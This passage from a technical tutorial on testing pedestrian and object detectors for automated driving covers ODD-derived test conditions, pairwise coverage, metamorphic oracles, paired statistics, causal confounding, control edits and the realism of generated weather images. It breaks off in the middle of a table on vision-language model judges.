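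## Which variations belong in the set, and what is the correct answer on each?

Once a tester can add fog or a new obstacle to a scene, producing more test cases takes little effort. It is harder to choose a few thousand variations from the millions available and decide what the detector should output on each. Software testers use the term "test oracle" for the rule for judging whether an output is correct.

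### From the ODD to a list of conditions

The ODD provides a first list of variations. If a car's makers specify that it works in daylight, in rain and in fog down to a stated visibility, the set needs rain and fog, including fog close to the limit, and can leave out night. The ODD does not show which of these conditions are dangerous, so engineers add a hazard analysis, asking how each condition could lead to a wrong output and then to harm.

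CV-HAZOP, a checklist for computer vision, can help identify variations to include. It combines properties of the light, scene or camera with guide words such as "more". For example, "light intensity" and "more" suggest overexposed objects. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) reviewed its 1,470 entries and kept 954 as relevant to safety and to edits of a single image, dropping entries about changes over time, for instance.

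*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use recorded data to find conditions that experts have missed. Experts first draw a network of the conditions, such as occlusion, that they expect to cause missed objects, and software fits the network's probabilities to labelled LiDAR data. The experts then examine scenes whose outcomes are improbable under the fitted network, looking for a condition that it lacks. One such scene contained cars loaded on a trailer but also labelling errors, so an improbable outcome does not always point to a new condition. After adding a condition, the experts check whether fewer scenes have improbable outcomes.

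In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) go further and derive the whole ODD from recordings. They argue that experts can often state the range of a single condition but struggle to say how conditions constrain each other, such as how weather affects an aircraft's landing speed. In their method, a combination of conditions belongs to the ODD if it is close enough to recorded ones. This excludes impossible combinations, but it would also exclude sleet if nobody had recorded any.

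Continuous conditions such as visibility need a few test levels, and a poor choice of levels can hide a weakness. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) converts the five fog strengths of a standard corruption benchmark into metres, and finds median visibilities from 110 metres for the weakest to 55 metres for the strongest, with wide variation between images. Across these five strengths, the accuracy of the vision-language models tested varied by only 2.2 percentage points. Across a wider range of visibility, it varied by 55.4 points. A tester who relied on the standard strengths would have concluded that fog hardly affects accuracy. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) sets its synthetic fog directly in metres, at 75, 50 and 30, to find where detection begins to degrade.

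### Covering every pair of values

Ten conditions with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testers of ordinary software faced this problem long before neural networks, and they commonly require only that every pair of values from two different conditions appear together in at least one test.

Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs. Each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each image has a value for all ten conditions, so it covers 45 combinations, one from each pair. Covering all 720 therefore takes at least 16 images, and standard algorithms find sets of about 30. Covering every triple means covering 7,680 combinations, which takes at least 64 images.

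Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turn this into a measure called *k*-projection coverage. In its simplest form, it is the share of all feasible combinations of *k* condition values that the test set contains. Full coverage requires every value to appear at least once when *k* = 1, and every full combination to appear at least once when *k* equals the number of conditions. Testers can also weight important values more heavily. If night has a weight of 3 and fog a weight of 2, full coverage requires 3 × 2 = 6 images of fog at night instead of one.

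Their worked example has six conditions. Weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the other five conditions have two values each: whether the road is straight or curved, whether it has one lane or two, which lane the car is in, whether there is a car ahead, and whether there is an oncoming car. These give 96 full combinations but only 70 pairs of values from different conditions. One pair is impossible, because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting from five images, their tool proposed six more and rendered them in Carla, and the 11 images together covered the remaining 69 pairs.

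Each pair in a counterfactual test set consists of a source image and an edited version of it. To cover fog at night, a tester adds fog to a night scene. Comparing the component's output on the two versions shows how fog affects it in the dark.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. Those studies examined conventional programs, and there is no obvious reason to expect neural networks to follow the same pattern. A detector that fails only for distant pedestrians in dark clothes on wet roads at dusk could pass a test set that covers every pair of conditions.

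The way a tester divides up the conditions also matters, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. Suppose "light fog", "dense fog", "light rain" and "heavy rain" are four values of one condition. Covering all pairs then guarantees a case of dense fog at night. If the tester instead lists the type of weather and its strength as separate conditions, the set gets smaller, but it can cover every pair without including dense fog at night, because its only night cases may be light fog and heavy rain.

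The most serious limitation is that coverage measures only what is on the list. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) measured coverage on RailSem19, a public collection of images taken from the front of trains and trams. The test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but none showed fog, which was not among the labels.

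### Searching for failures

Sahu and Carlan looked for missing conditions of this kind by borrowing from defect-based testing, in which a good test case is one likely to reveal a fault. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of test data, such as pair coverage, and state which kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Apply the measure, and add data if the result falls short of the target.
3. Run the component on the new data. A drop in performance means that the new data are useful, and testers can use the size of the drop to decide which data to keep.
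4. Repeat with a different measure, to look for other kinds of defect.

They tried it on two components. The first recognises stop signs and missed 3.33% of them in the original test images. Snow was missing from the conditions covered, so they added artificial snow, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%. The second labels the pixels of railway scenes. Its mean IoU was 57.68% on 1,000 test images and fell to 43.87% when they added artificial fog to all of them. Mean IoU is an average over classes, so the fall does not show how much of the track the component lost.

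They also built artificial images that activated unusual combinations of neurons in the stop-sign network, and the network missed 98.33% of the signs. This result is much harder to interpret than the one for snow, because nobody knows whether a camera on a road would ever record such images.

The search can also start from a single decision. Zemni, Chen and colleagues, in *OCTET*, look for the smallest change to a street scene that flips a model's output. Their image generator represents a scene as up to 40 "blobs", each of which has a position, a size, a shape and a code for its appearance. The software first finds the blobs that best reproduce a given photograph. It then adjusts them to minimise

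*L*(decision) + *λ* · *L*(distance)

where the first term is small when the model gives the opposite answer, the second adds up the changes to all the blobs, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The form of the second term favours changing a few objects over changing many slightly. A user can also restrict the search to one car, or to appearance and not position.

In one scene, a model that judged whether the car could stop changed its answer to "stop" when a vehicle other than the one directly ahead had its brake lights on. Zemni and colleagues had not expected this. To test whether such images help people notice a model's flaws, they deliberately trained a model so that cars on the left affected its judgement of whether the car could turn right. Of the 20 people who saw the counterfactual images, 65% mentioned the left side when describing the model's behaviour, compared with none of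 the 20 who saw only the original images and decisions.

A flipped decision can still be correct. *OCTET* sometimes flips an answer by moving the car ahead closer, and a driver should respond to that. The search is best used to suggest conditions to test. A tester who learns about the brake lights can add "brake lights on in the next lane" to the list, decide the correct answer, and apply the edit to scenes not used in the search.

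A set chosen to provoke failures cannot be used to estimate how often they happen, so that estimate needs fresh scenes. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 60 of 1,000 randomly chosen foggy scenes, a rate of 6%. If a filter that favours difficult images keeps 100 of those scenes, including 50 of the misses, the rate rises to 50%. A stricter filter could raise it close to 100% with the same detector and fog. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) used the detector's own error signal to steer an image generator towards backgrounds that cause mistakes, and 6.58% of the generated images caused one. This figure depends on how strongly the signal steered the generator.

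Such a set is also unfair for comparing detectors. If testers keep the images that detector A fails on, detector B will probably score better on them even if the two are equally good overall.

### Small parts of the ODD and plain cubes

Another way to limit the number of cases is to divide the ODD into parts small enough to test thoroughly. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, did this for a simulated shunting locomotive at the Munich North freight yard. Their part of the ODD is a single movement from one track to another, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divided the route into four scenarios, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complex.

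They also replaced the open-ended list of possible obstacles with cubes. A locomotive has to stop for anything in its path, so they argue that it only needs to detect an obstacle, not identify it. The cubes had edges of 0.5 to 3 metres in steps of 0.5, from the smallest object that the locomotive should detect to roughly the size of a freight wagon. They ran each of the eight scenario variants once with each of the six cube sizes and once with no cube as a control, which made 56 runs.

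The locomotive's software groups nearby LiDAR points into objects without a trained network. It detected the small cubes, but detection became intermittent as the edge length approached 2 metres and failed above that, because the default grouping settings did not suit large objects. A tester who tried only the smallest cubes, assuming that bigger obstacles are easier to detect, would have passed this software.

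Some runs failed for reasons outside object detection. The digital map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, so its line cut across the curves and the locomotive stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track. In one control run, the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there. Schäfer and Cichon scored only whether the locomotive stopped safely or crashed, so they had to look at the software's internal messages to tell these causes apart.

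Cubes suit a component whose job is to report any obstacle, but not the pedestrian detector in the running example, which has learned to recognise people and would be correct to ignore a cube.

### What the output should do when the scene changes

Labelling every edited image by hand would be slow, so testers often check the outputs against metamorphic relations, as *DeepTest* does. For a detector *D*, a source input *x* and an edited version *x*′, the simplest relation is *D*(*x*′) ≈ *D*(*x*). *TigAug* (2025), a tool for testing traffic-light detectors, applies this relation to changes in weather and camera effects, since these do not change which signal the light is showing.

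*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) reports that requiring exactly equal outputs raises many false alarms, because boxes drift slightly between versions. The sign is therefore ≈ instead of =, and the tester needs a tolerance, such as an IoU of at least 0.5 between the two boxes.

Even with a tolerance, an output can count as unchanged and still be wrong. Hu and colleagues distinguish *prediction-preservation*, which compares the two outputs with each other, from *correctness-preservation*, which compares both with the true labels. A detector that misses the woman in both the clear image and the foggy one has preserved its prediction, although both outputs are wrong. Prediction-preservation needs no labels, so it is useful for large collections of unlabelled recordings, but a safety test should check outputs against the true labels wherever they exist.

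Other edits should change the output in a known way, so that *D*(*x*′) ≈ *τ*(*D*(*x*)), where *τ* is the change the edit should cause. If *TigAug* turns a red light green, the reported state should become green and the box should stay where it is. If a tester inserts a pedestrian, the output should gain one box at the chosen place and keep all the others. Removing a pedestrian should remove one box, unless the edit reveals someone behind them. The tolerance must allow for imprecise editing as well as imprecise detection.

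Neither relation holds when an edit hides the object. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists relations that ChatGPT drafted for vehicle perception, including one under which the system should still detect partially occluded objects. Without a limit on occlusion, that relation would require a detector to find a pedestrian when only one shoe is visible. Beyond some level of occlusion, the correct rule is to allow the detector to miss the object.

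Hu and colleagues measured how much an image can change before people become less accurate at recognizing what it shows. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". For each of eight kinds of change, such as frost or blur, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images and their originals. The researchers measured the strength of a change on a scale from 0, for no visible harm, to 1, for a complete loss of visual information. Human accuracy held up under artificial frost until the strength reached 0.84, so a classifier's accuracy should not drop within that range either. The limit was 0.61 on a collection of much smaller images, so it does not transfer between kinds of image.

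When the scene's geometry is known, a simulator can count visible pixels instead. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026), a study of robot arms, counts an object as visible if at least 40 of its pixels are visible. It also shows that the detector's confidence can't replace this count, because confidence reflected whether an object of the right category was present, not whether the particular target was visible.

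Counting pixels does not work for fog, which reduces contrast without covering anyone up. For the woman 40 metres away, the tester can use the fog equation instead. Under a simple rule, the detector must find her if visibility is at least 40 metres, which means that at least 5% of the light from her reaches the camera.

| Visibility | Light reaching the camera from 40 m | Difference between coat and pavement, in brightness levels | Expected output |
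|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 51 | Must find her |
| 150 m | 44.9% | 23 | Must find her |
| 50 m | 9.1% | 4.6 | Must find her |
| 30 m | 1.8% | 0.9 | May miss her |

At 30 metres' visibility, her coat differs from the pavement by less than one brightness level, so the image contains almost nothing to detect. The 50-metre case is more debatable, because the difference is still under five levels but her box covers 5,000 pixels, which may be enough to make her detectable. Showing such images to people, as Hu and colleagues did, would be a reasonable check. Cases near the limit also need care because the estimated distances can be wrong by about 15%. At a nominal visibility of 42 metres, for example, she could fall on either side of the limit.

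The choice of rule has a large effect on the result. Suppose a detector misses 60 of 200 pedestrians in fog, or 30%. If 40 of the missed pedestrians are beyond the visibility limit, and no one else is, a rule that excludes them lowers the rate to 20 of 160, or 12.5%. Testers should therefore fix the rule before they run the detector, and report how many cases it removed.

The car can still hit the woman when the rule excuses the detector for missing her in fog. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If visibility is 30 metres, the rule requires the detector to find her once she is within 30 metres, which leaves enough room to stop. If visibility is 20 metres, the requirement begins too late, so the car has to drive more slowly or the ODD has to exclude such fog.

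### How labelling and matching rules alter the score

People who agree that the detector should find the woman may still disagree about whether it did. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices that decide this, including how far the reference labels reach, how hidden objects are treated, which areas count, how close a detection must be to a label, and whether one detection may match several labels. The table applies some of these choices to invented examples.

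| What the detector does | Score under one rule | Score under another |
|---|---|---|
| In fog, its box around the woman is 20 pixels off | IoU of at least 0.5: missed | Centres within 2 metres: found |
| It reports only the rear 4 metres of a 12-metre lorry | Centres within 2 metres: one miss and one false alarm | Rear ends within 2 metres: found |
| It draws one box between two cyclists riding side by side | One detection per label: one found, one missed | Several labels per detection: both found |
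| It reports a cyclist as a pedestrian | Classes must agree: one miss and one false alarm | Any road user counts: found |

In the first row, if the woman is 1.7 metres tall and her box is 100 pixels high, 20 pixels correspond to about a third of a metre. The IoU-based rule records a failure in fog, but the distance-based rule records no change. In the second row, the standard rule penalises the detector even though the lorry's rear is the part a following car could hit.

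The tracking benchmark for nuScenes, the driving dataset from which Panda and colleagues took their images, involves many such choices. A detection matches a label if their centres are within 2 metres of each other, measured along the ground, and their classes agree. Each detection can match only one label. Objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on their class, do not count. Annotators label an object only if at least one LiDAR or radar point falls on it.

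That last rule could distort a counterfactual test. Fog weakens LiDAR echoes, so some pedestrians who have a point in the clear scan would have none in the foggy one. If the tester applied the rule to each version separately, the pedestrians who are hardest to detect would be dropped from the foggy half, and the detector would seem to perform well. The tester should keep each pedestrian in both versions or remove them from both.

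Timing raises similar questions. A detector that reports a pedestrian one frame late has missed that frame, but the delay may make no difference to the driving software. Hoss concludes that no fully objective definition of a miss exists, because human labellers have to use judgement and no labelling policy anticipates every case. Testers can publish their rules for what counts as a miss, and in a counterfactual test they should apply the same rules to both versions.

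### Scoring the pairs

Suppose the set contains 1,000 independent test cases, each with one pedestrian who is visible in both versions, and the detector gives these results:

| | Found in the edited version | Missed in the edited version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found in the original** | 930 | 50 | 980 |
| **Missed in the original** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

The detector is right on 98.0% of the originals and 93.5% of the edited versions, a drop of 4.5 percentage points. Ruiz and colleagues use a different score, the share of correct predictions that stay correct after the edit, which here is 930 of 980, or 94.9%. A test of whether predictions stay the same would give 55 violations. These would include the five improvements but not the 15 pedestrians whom the detector missed both times.

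McNemar's test checks whether a drop like this could be chance. It uses only the 55 cases in which the two results differ, because the other 945 favour neither version. If the edit made no difference overall, each of the 55 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 27 or 28 would be losses. In fact 50 are. With *b* = 50 losses and *c* = 5 gains, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 45² / 55 = 36.8

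Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of 36.8 or higher about once in a billion. Treating the originals and the edited versions as two unrelated samples of 1,000 would give a statistic of about 25. The paired test is more sensitive here because it ignores differences between scenes that affect both versions equally.

The size of the drop matters more for safety than the statistic. From the same table, a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 3.1 to 5.9 points. With 100,000 cases, 550 losses and 450 gains, the statistic would be 10, well above 3.84, but accuracy would have fallen by only 0.1 points. In a small set, a large drop can fall below the threshold. With 100 cases, five losses and one gain, the drop is 4 points, but six fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. The set is too small to tell whether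 fog affects the detector, so this result doesn't show that the detector handles fog well.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. A thousand consecutive frames of the same woman on the same kerb would fill the table but provide little more information than a single frame.

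## When performance drops, was the changed condition the cause?

A tester who has only ordinary recordings has to compare averages. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 5.6% of people by day and 14.6% at night. Darkness looks like the cause, but a detector that copes equally well with day and night could produce exactly these figures:

| | Day: people | Day: missed | Night: people | Night: missed |
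|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 800 | 16 (2%) | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Far | 200 | 40 (20%) | 700 | 140 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) | 1,000 | 146 (14.6%) |

The overall rates differ because the test drivers recorded country roads mostly after dark, and people there were further from the camera. The type of road is a confounder, a third variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that the two correlate even if neither affects the other (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025, *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*).

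Confounding can even make a harmful condition look helpful. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, tested an object detector on ACDC, a collection of real driving images in good and bad weather. The detector's average precision was 53.0% in fog and 32.3% in clear weather. The clear images contained smaller objects and more of the kinds that are hard to detect, which probably explains the gap.

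The simplest remedy is to compare results within bands, as the table does with near and far. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) groups vehicles by their size in the image and measures how far a detector's behaviour at night departs from its behaviour on clear days. The distance was between 1.77 and 2.36, while training and validation data from the same conditions differed by at most 0.44. The night difference appeared in every size band, so smaller vehicles at night cannot account for it. Rain by day, at 0.50, was barely above the 0.44 seen without any change in conditions. City and highway driving, both by day, were 1.14 apart, so a tester whose rainy recordings came mostly from highways could easily mistake an effect of the highway for an effect of rain.

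Bands soon have too little data, because every combination of attributes needs both day and night recordings. If nobody has recorded a nearby pedestrian at night, statistical adjustment cannot supply the comparison.

### Matching each pedestrian with the most similar one

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila avoided bands in their study of Carla's 3D pedestrian models by finding counterfactual pairs in data that already existed. Let *X* be the pedestrians who share one 3D model, *Y* those who share another, and *P*(*x*) the network's IoU on pedestrian *x*. The plain difference compares the two averages:

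Δ(plain) = mean of *P* over *X* − mean of *P* over *Y*

The matched difference takes four steps:

1. Describe each pedestrian by distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, area of the bounding box and position of its left edge, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pedestrian in the smaller group, find the nearest one in the larger group, using ordinary Euclidean distance between these descriptions.
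3. Drop every pair that is more than 0.2 apart.
4. Average the differences in IoU over the *n* pairs that remain:

Δ(matched) = (1/*n*) · Σ [*P*(*xᵢ*) − *P*(*yᵢ*)]

If the matched difference is much smaller than the plain one, the gap probably comes from some other difference between the groups, not from the 3D model. If the two differences are about the same, the 3D model remains a likely cause.

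Gannamaneni and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network, on 7,394 images from one simulated town. They compared the two lowest-scoring pedestrian models, numbers 9 and 23, with the four highest-scoring ones.

| Compared with | Model 9: plain gap | Model 9: matched gap | Model 23: plain gap | Model 23: matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Model 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
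| Model 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Model 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

The two models look equally bad before matching. After matching, model 9's disadvantage mostly disappears and model 23's grows slightly. Pairing pedestrians at random gave roughly the same gaps as before matching, so the change came from pairing similar pedestrians. Generating more training images of model 9 would probably be wasted effort, but more images of model 23 might help.

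Matching also suggests why the network did poorly on model 9. Its average IoU was 0.41 on the model 4 pedestrians matched to model 9, against 0.60 on the other model 4 pedestrians. Models 24 and 26 showed a similar gap. Model 9 had mostly appeared in situations that were hard whichever pedestrian model was used, and the tester can now look for what those situations have in common.

Gannamaneni and colleagues kept only pedestrians with an IoU above zero, which leaves out everyone the network missed completely. Their gaps therefore describe how accurately the network outlined people it had at least partly found. A pedestrian model that the network often missed altogether could appear to pose no problem in such an analysis, so anyone using the method for a safety test should include the missed pedestrians.

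The choice of attributes to match on also needs care. A child occupies fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, so matching on pixel count removes part of the effect of being a child. Matching pedestrians in fog and in clear weather on contrast would likewise remove part of the effect of fog, because fog causes misses by lowering contrast. Distance is safe to match on here because fog does not change how far away pedestrians are.

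An average over all pairs can also hide a gap that exists only in some of them. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), another study in Carla, finds that detectors do poorly on small-bodied pedestrians, but the disparity disappears close to the vehicle. Foster and colleagues would handle this with an interaction term, which lets the estimated effect of body size vary with distance.

Real photographs don't come with a table of attributes. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to label them automatically, and then corrected for its mistakes. Suppose CLIP sorts pedestrians by dark clothing. It is right about 70% of those it labels "dark" and 90% of those it labels "not dark", and the detector misses 15.5% of the first group and 6.5% of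 the other. If *a* is the true miss rate for dark clothing and *b* the rate for other clothing, then

0.155 = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*
0.065 = 0.1*a* + 0.9*b*

which gives *a* = 20% and *b* = 5%. Labelling errors had shrunk a gap of 15 points to 9. The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, and the experiments showed that this does not always hold. It would be surprising if it did, because a distant, half-hidden person is difficult for both.

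No method can match on an attribute that nobody recorded. For such cases, Foster and colleagues suggest an instrumental variable, which affects the supposed cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and is independent of the unrecorded attribute. For example, suppose clothing was not recorded, but the camera picked its exposure setting at random. If one step up in exposure raises image brightness by 20 levels and lowers the miss rate by 1 percentage point, the estimate is that each level of brightness lowers the miss rate by 0.05 points, whatever people were wearing. But a longer exposure also blurs anyone who is walking, so the setting affects the miss rate through blur as well as brightness, which biases the estimate. Camera data will seldom meet such strict conditions.

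### Bright images and brightened images

A causal Bayesian network makes such assumptions explicit. It is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) gives a small example in which weather affects an object's luminance, and both weather and luminance affect the camera's ability to detect the object.

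Does high luminance reduce misses? One can look at the images in which luminance happens to be high, or one can ask what would happen if something made it high in every image. The two calculations use the same miss rates but weight the weather differently:

| | Sun | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at high luminance | 4% | 8% | 10.5% |
| Share of high-luminance images | 82.5% | 15% | 2.5% |
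| Share of all images | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The observed probability of a miss is 0.825 × 4% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.025 × 10.5% = 4.76%. The interventional probability, which Pearl writes with a "do", is

*P*(miss | do(luminance = high)) = 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%.

The "do" is the action step of Pearl's three, applied to a whole population of images instead of one. In the diagram, it deletes the arrow from weather to luminance, because weather no longer decides how bright the object is. The same sums for the other levels give:

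| Luminance | Observed miss rate | Interventional miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Performance is best at high luminance in the observed figures, but only because most bright images show sunny weather. In the interventional figures, high luminance gives the worst performance of the three luminance levels.

Suppose an engineer adds a step that adjusts each picture's brightness before the detector receives it. If the engineer relied on the observed figures, they would push pictures towards high brightness, which would make the system slightly less safe by raising the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. If they used the interventional figures instead, they would aim for medium brightness, and the rate would fall slightly, to 5.39%.

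Gansch and colleagues find the same problem in a larger example with two sensors. Based on correlation, they would expect removing all occlusion to reduce the system's misses by a factor of 2.49, but the causal calculation gives 1.97. Dense traffic hides objects from one sensor and separately degrades the other, so the correlation-based estimate attributes to occlusion some misses that the traffic would cause anyway.

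All of these probabilities are illustrative and do not come from a real perception system. An earlier Bosch study, *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2021), used real data, about 20,000 labelled LiDAR instances, mostly from highways near Stuttgart. Experts drew the arrows, and software estimated the probabilities separately for each 20-by-10-metre patch of ground. The area covered has room for 140 such patches, so the data for each seven-variable network averaged only about 140 instances. The arrows rest on the experts' judgement. Correlation alone cannot even show whether luminance affects detection or the reverse.

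### What else an edit changes

The road, the distance and the woman's coat are the same in both images of an edited pair, so we can rule them out as causes without such a diagram. But most edits change more than the condition they are labelled with.

Shapiro and colleagues wrote a simple method for turning a clear photograph into a rainy one. It removes 60% of the colour, shifts the rest towards blue, darkens the picture in two different ways, draws up to 1,500 slanting streaks, puts drops on the windscreen and blurs the result twice. Their rainy settings in Carla also raise the cloud cover, puddles and wind along with the rainfall, and they draw the sun's height and direction at random for each condition, so shadows can move as well. They were making training data, where combining changes is not a fault. But when a picture like this is used as a test case, it can show only that one or more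 of these changes caused the miss.

Instructions to an image editor leave even more of the scene free to change. *CLAP* (2026), a study of driving models, prompts the editor to add rain or dusk while preserving the road layout and camera viewpoint, but lets the weather, lighting and sky change together.

Whether bundling matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A test of whether the detector works in rain should include the dark sky and the wet road. Blur left by the generator is different, because the car will never meet it. And an engineer who has to choose between better wipers and a more light-sensitive camera needs to know which part of the rain does the damage. For that, the tester can apply the parts separately. Suppose a detector gives these results on 1,000 pedestrians:

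| Version | Missed |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
| Darkened only | 50 |
| Streaks only | 30 |
| Darkened, with streaks | 90 |

Darkness alone adds 30 misses to the original 20, and streaks alone add 10, so the total would be 60 if the effects simply added up. The actual total is 90 because another 30 misses happen only when both are present. A tester with just the first and last rows would know that "rain" adds 70 misses and might well blame the streaks, which do little harm in good light. Testing the changes separately and together is easy with a simulator or a recipe, where each step can be turned on or off independently. It is much harder with a text prompt, since an editor asked for rain under a bright sky may darken the sky anyway.

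### Control edits

A tester can measure how much of a drop comes from the editor itself by having it regenerate the picture without changing the condition. Yin and colleagues did this for segmentation models, and regeneration alone lowered mean IoU by 1.2 points. The editor's share can be far larger. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 500 everyday photographs, in which a model judged whether a statement agreed with the picture. An editor removed one object from each photograph and, as a control, made another version with instructions to preserve everything. The model's answer changed in 9.4% of cases after the removal and in 3.6% after the control. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. The removals clearly had an effect of their own, but without the control,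 a tester would have overstated that effect by more than half in the first case and reported more than double its true size in the second.

A counterfactual test case would consist of the original image, a regenerated clear version and a foggy version. If the detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in the originals, 30 in the regenerated images and 65 in the foggy ones, regeneration accounts for 10 of the 45 extra misses and fog for 35. The paired comparison should therefore be between the regenerated and foggy versions, and all three versions need the same resizing and file compression.

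Telling the editor to change nothing probably underestimates how much editing itself affects the detector, because the editor may return something close to a copy, whereas adding fog forces it to repaint the whole street. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) describes a trade-off of this kind, in which following the prompt more closely can make the result less faithful to the source image. A stricter control would ask for an equally large change that should not affect detection, such as repainting the house fronts behind a pedestrian in another colour. If the detector then misses the pedestrian about as often as it does in fog, the test provides little evidence that fog caused the drop.

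Controls measure average damage, so testers also need to check individual images. The vision-language study rejected an edit if more than 20% of the pixels had changed, or if less than half of the changed area lay on the object to be removed. Only 36% of the candidates from one dataset and 41% from the other passed both this check and an earlier one that there was an object to remove. In a manual audit of 141 examples, 88% had a correct edit and description. The pixel limits work for removing objects but not for adding fog, which changes nearly every pixel by design.

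Some teams use another model to check weather edits. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used a multimodal model to identify the scene type, season and weather in each edited aerial image, then corrected the labels to match. This catches an edit that also turned summer into winter, but not one that moved a car. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses a panel of vision-language models to judge whether the edit preserved the content of the original scene, which is closer to the check needed for a pedestrian test.

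Simulator tests also need a control run. Foster and colleagues report that pedestrians in CARLA move at random even when the user fixes the random seed, and that some never appear because another pedestrian is standing on their starting point. If a tester runs a scenario once in clear weather and once in fog, a pedestrian may be somewhere else the second time. Running the clear version twice would expose the problem. Shapiro and colleagues avoided it by recording every vehicle's and pedestrian's pose in the clear run and replaying those poses in the other weather.

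## How can one tell whether generated test inputs are realistic enough?

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 65 of 1,000 people in generated fog. The tester would like to conclude that it would also miss about 6.5% of such people in real fog. That follows only if the generated images are realistic, and researchers use the word for three different properties:

- Visual realism: people, or AI models standing in for them, find the image convincing as a photograph of a foggy street.
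- Statistical similarity: measurements on a set of generated images, such as colours or the features that a neural network extracts, follow the same distribution as on real foggy images.
- Behavioural agreement: the detector makes the same errors on generated images as on real ones.

Only behavioural agreement bears directly on a test result, because the result is a claim about how the detector behaves. The other two are indirect evidence of it and can mislead. An image may look real to every viewer even though its fog is only half as dense as labelled, so the detector finds the woman at 40 metres too easily. Crude artificial snow that looks fake to everyone may still affect a detector in much the same way as real snow.

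The difference between a component's behaviour on generated inputs and on real ones is the simulation-to-reality gap. Working with pairs can remove part of it, as these invented miss rates show:

| | Clear | Fog | Extra misses in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 2% | 9% | 7 points |
| Simulator A | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| Simulator B | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

Simulator A overstates the detector's miss rate in both kinds of weather, but it correctly estimates the effect of fog. Simulator B comes closer to the true miss rate in fog, but its estimate of the effect is badly wrong. Determining which simulator estimates the effect correctly requires some real images of fog.

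### Asking a jury of models

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, cited in the previous section for its check on scene content, is mainly about visual realism. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues took 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC, a collection of real driving images in good and bad weather, and used six methods to add fog, rain, snow and darkness to each. Two, imgaug and albumentations, are libraries of fixed rules that change brightness or add noise. The other four, Qwen Image Edit Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Image-1 and Flux Kontext, are AI editors that follow written instructions.

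Three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the edits. Each model received the original and edited images side by side, and accepted the edit only if the weather looked convincing and the rest of the scene had stayed the same. This gave 480 verdicts per method. The last column of the table shows a statistical distance from real images, explained below; lower is better.

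| Method | Accepted, all three judges | Accepted, Gemini as the only judge | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
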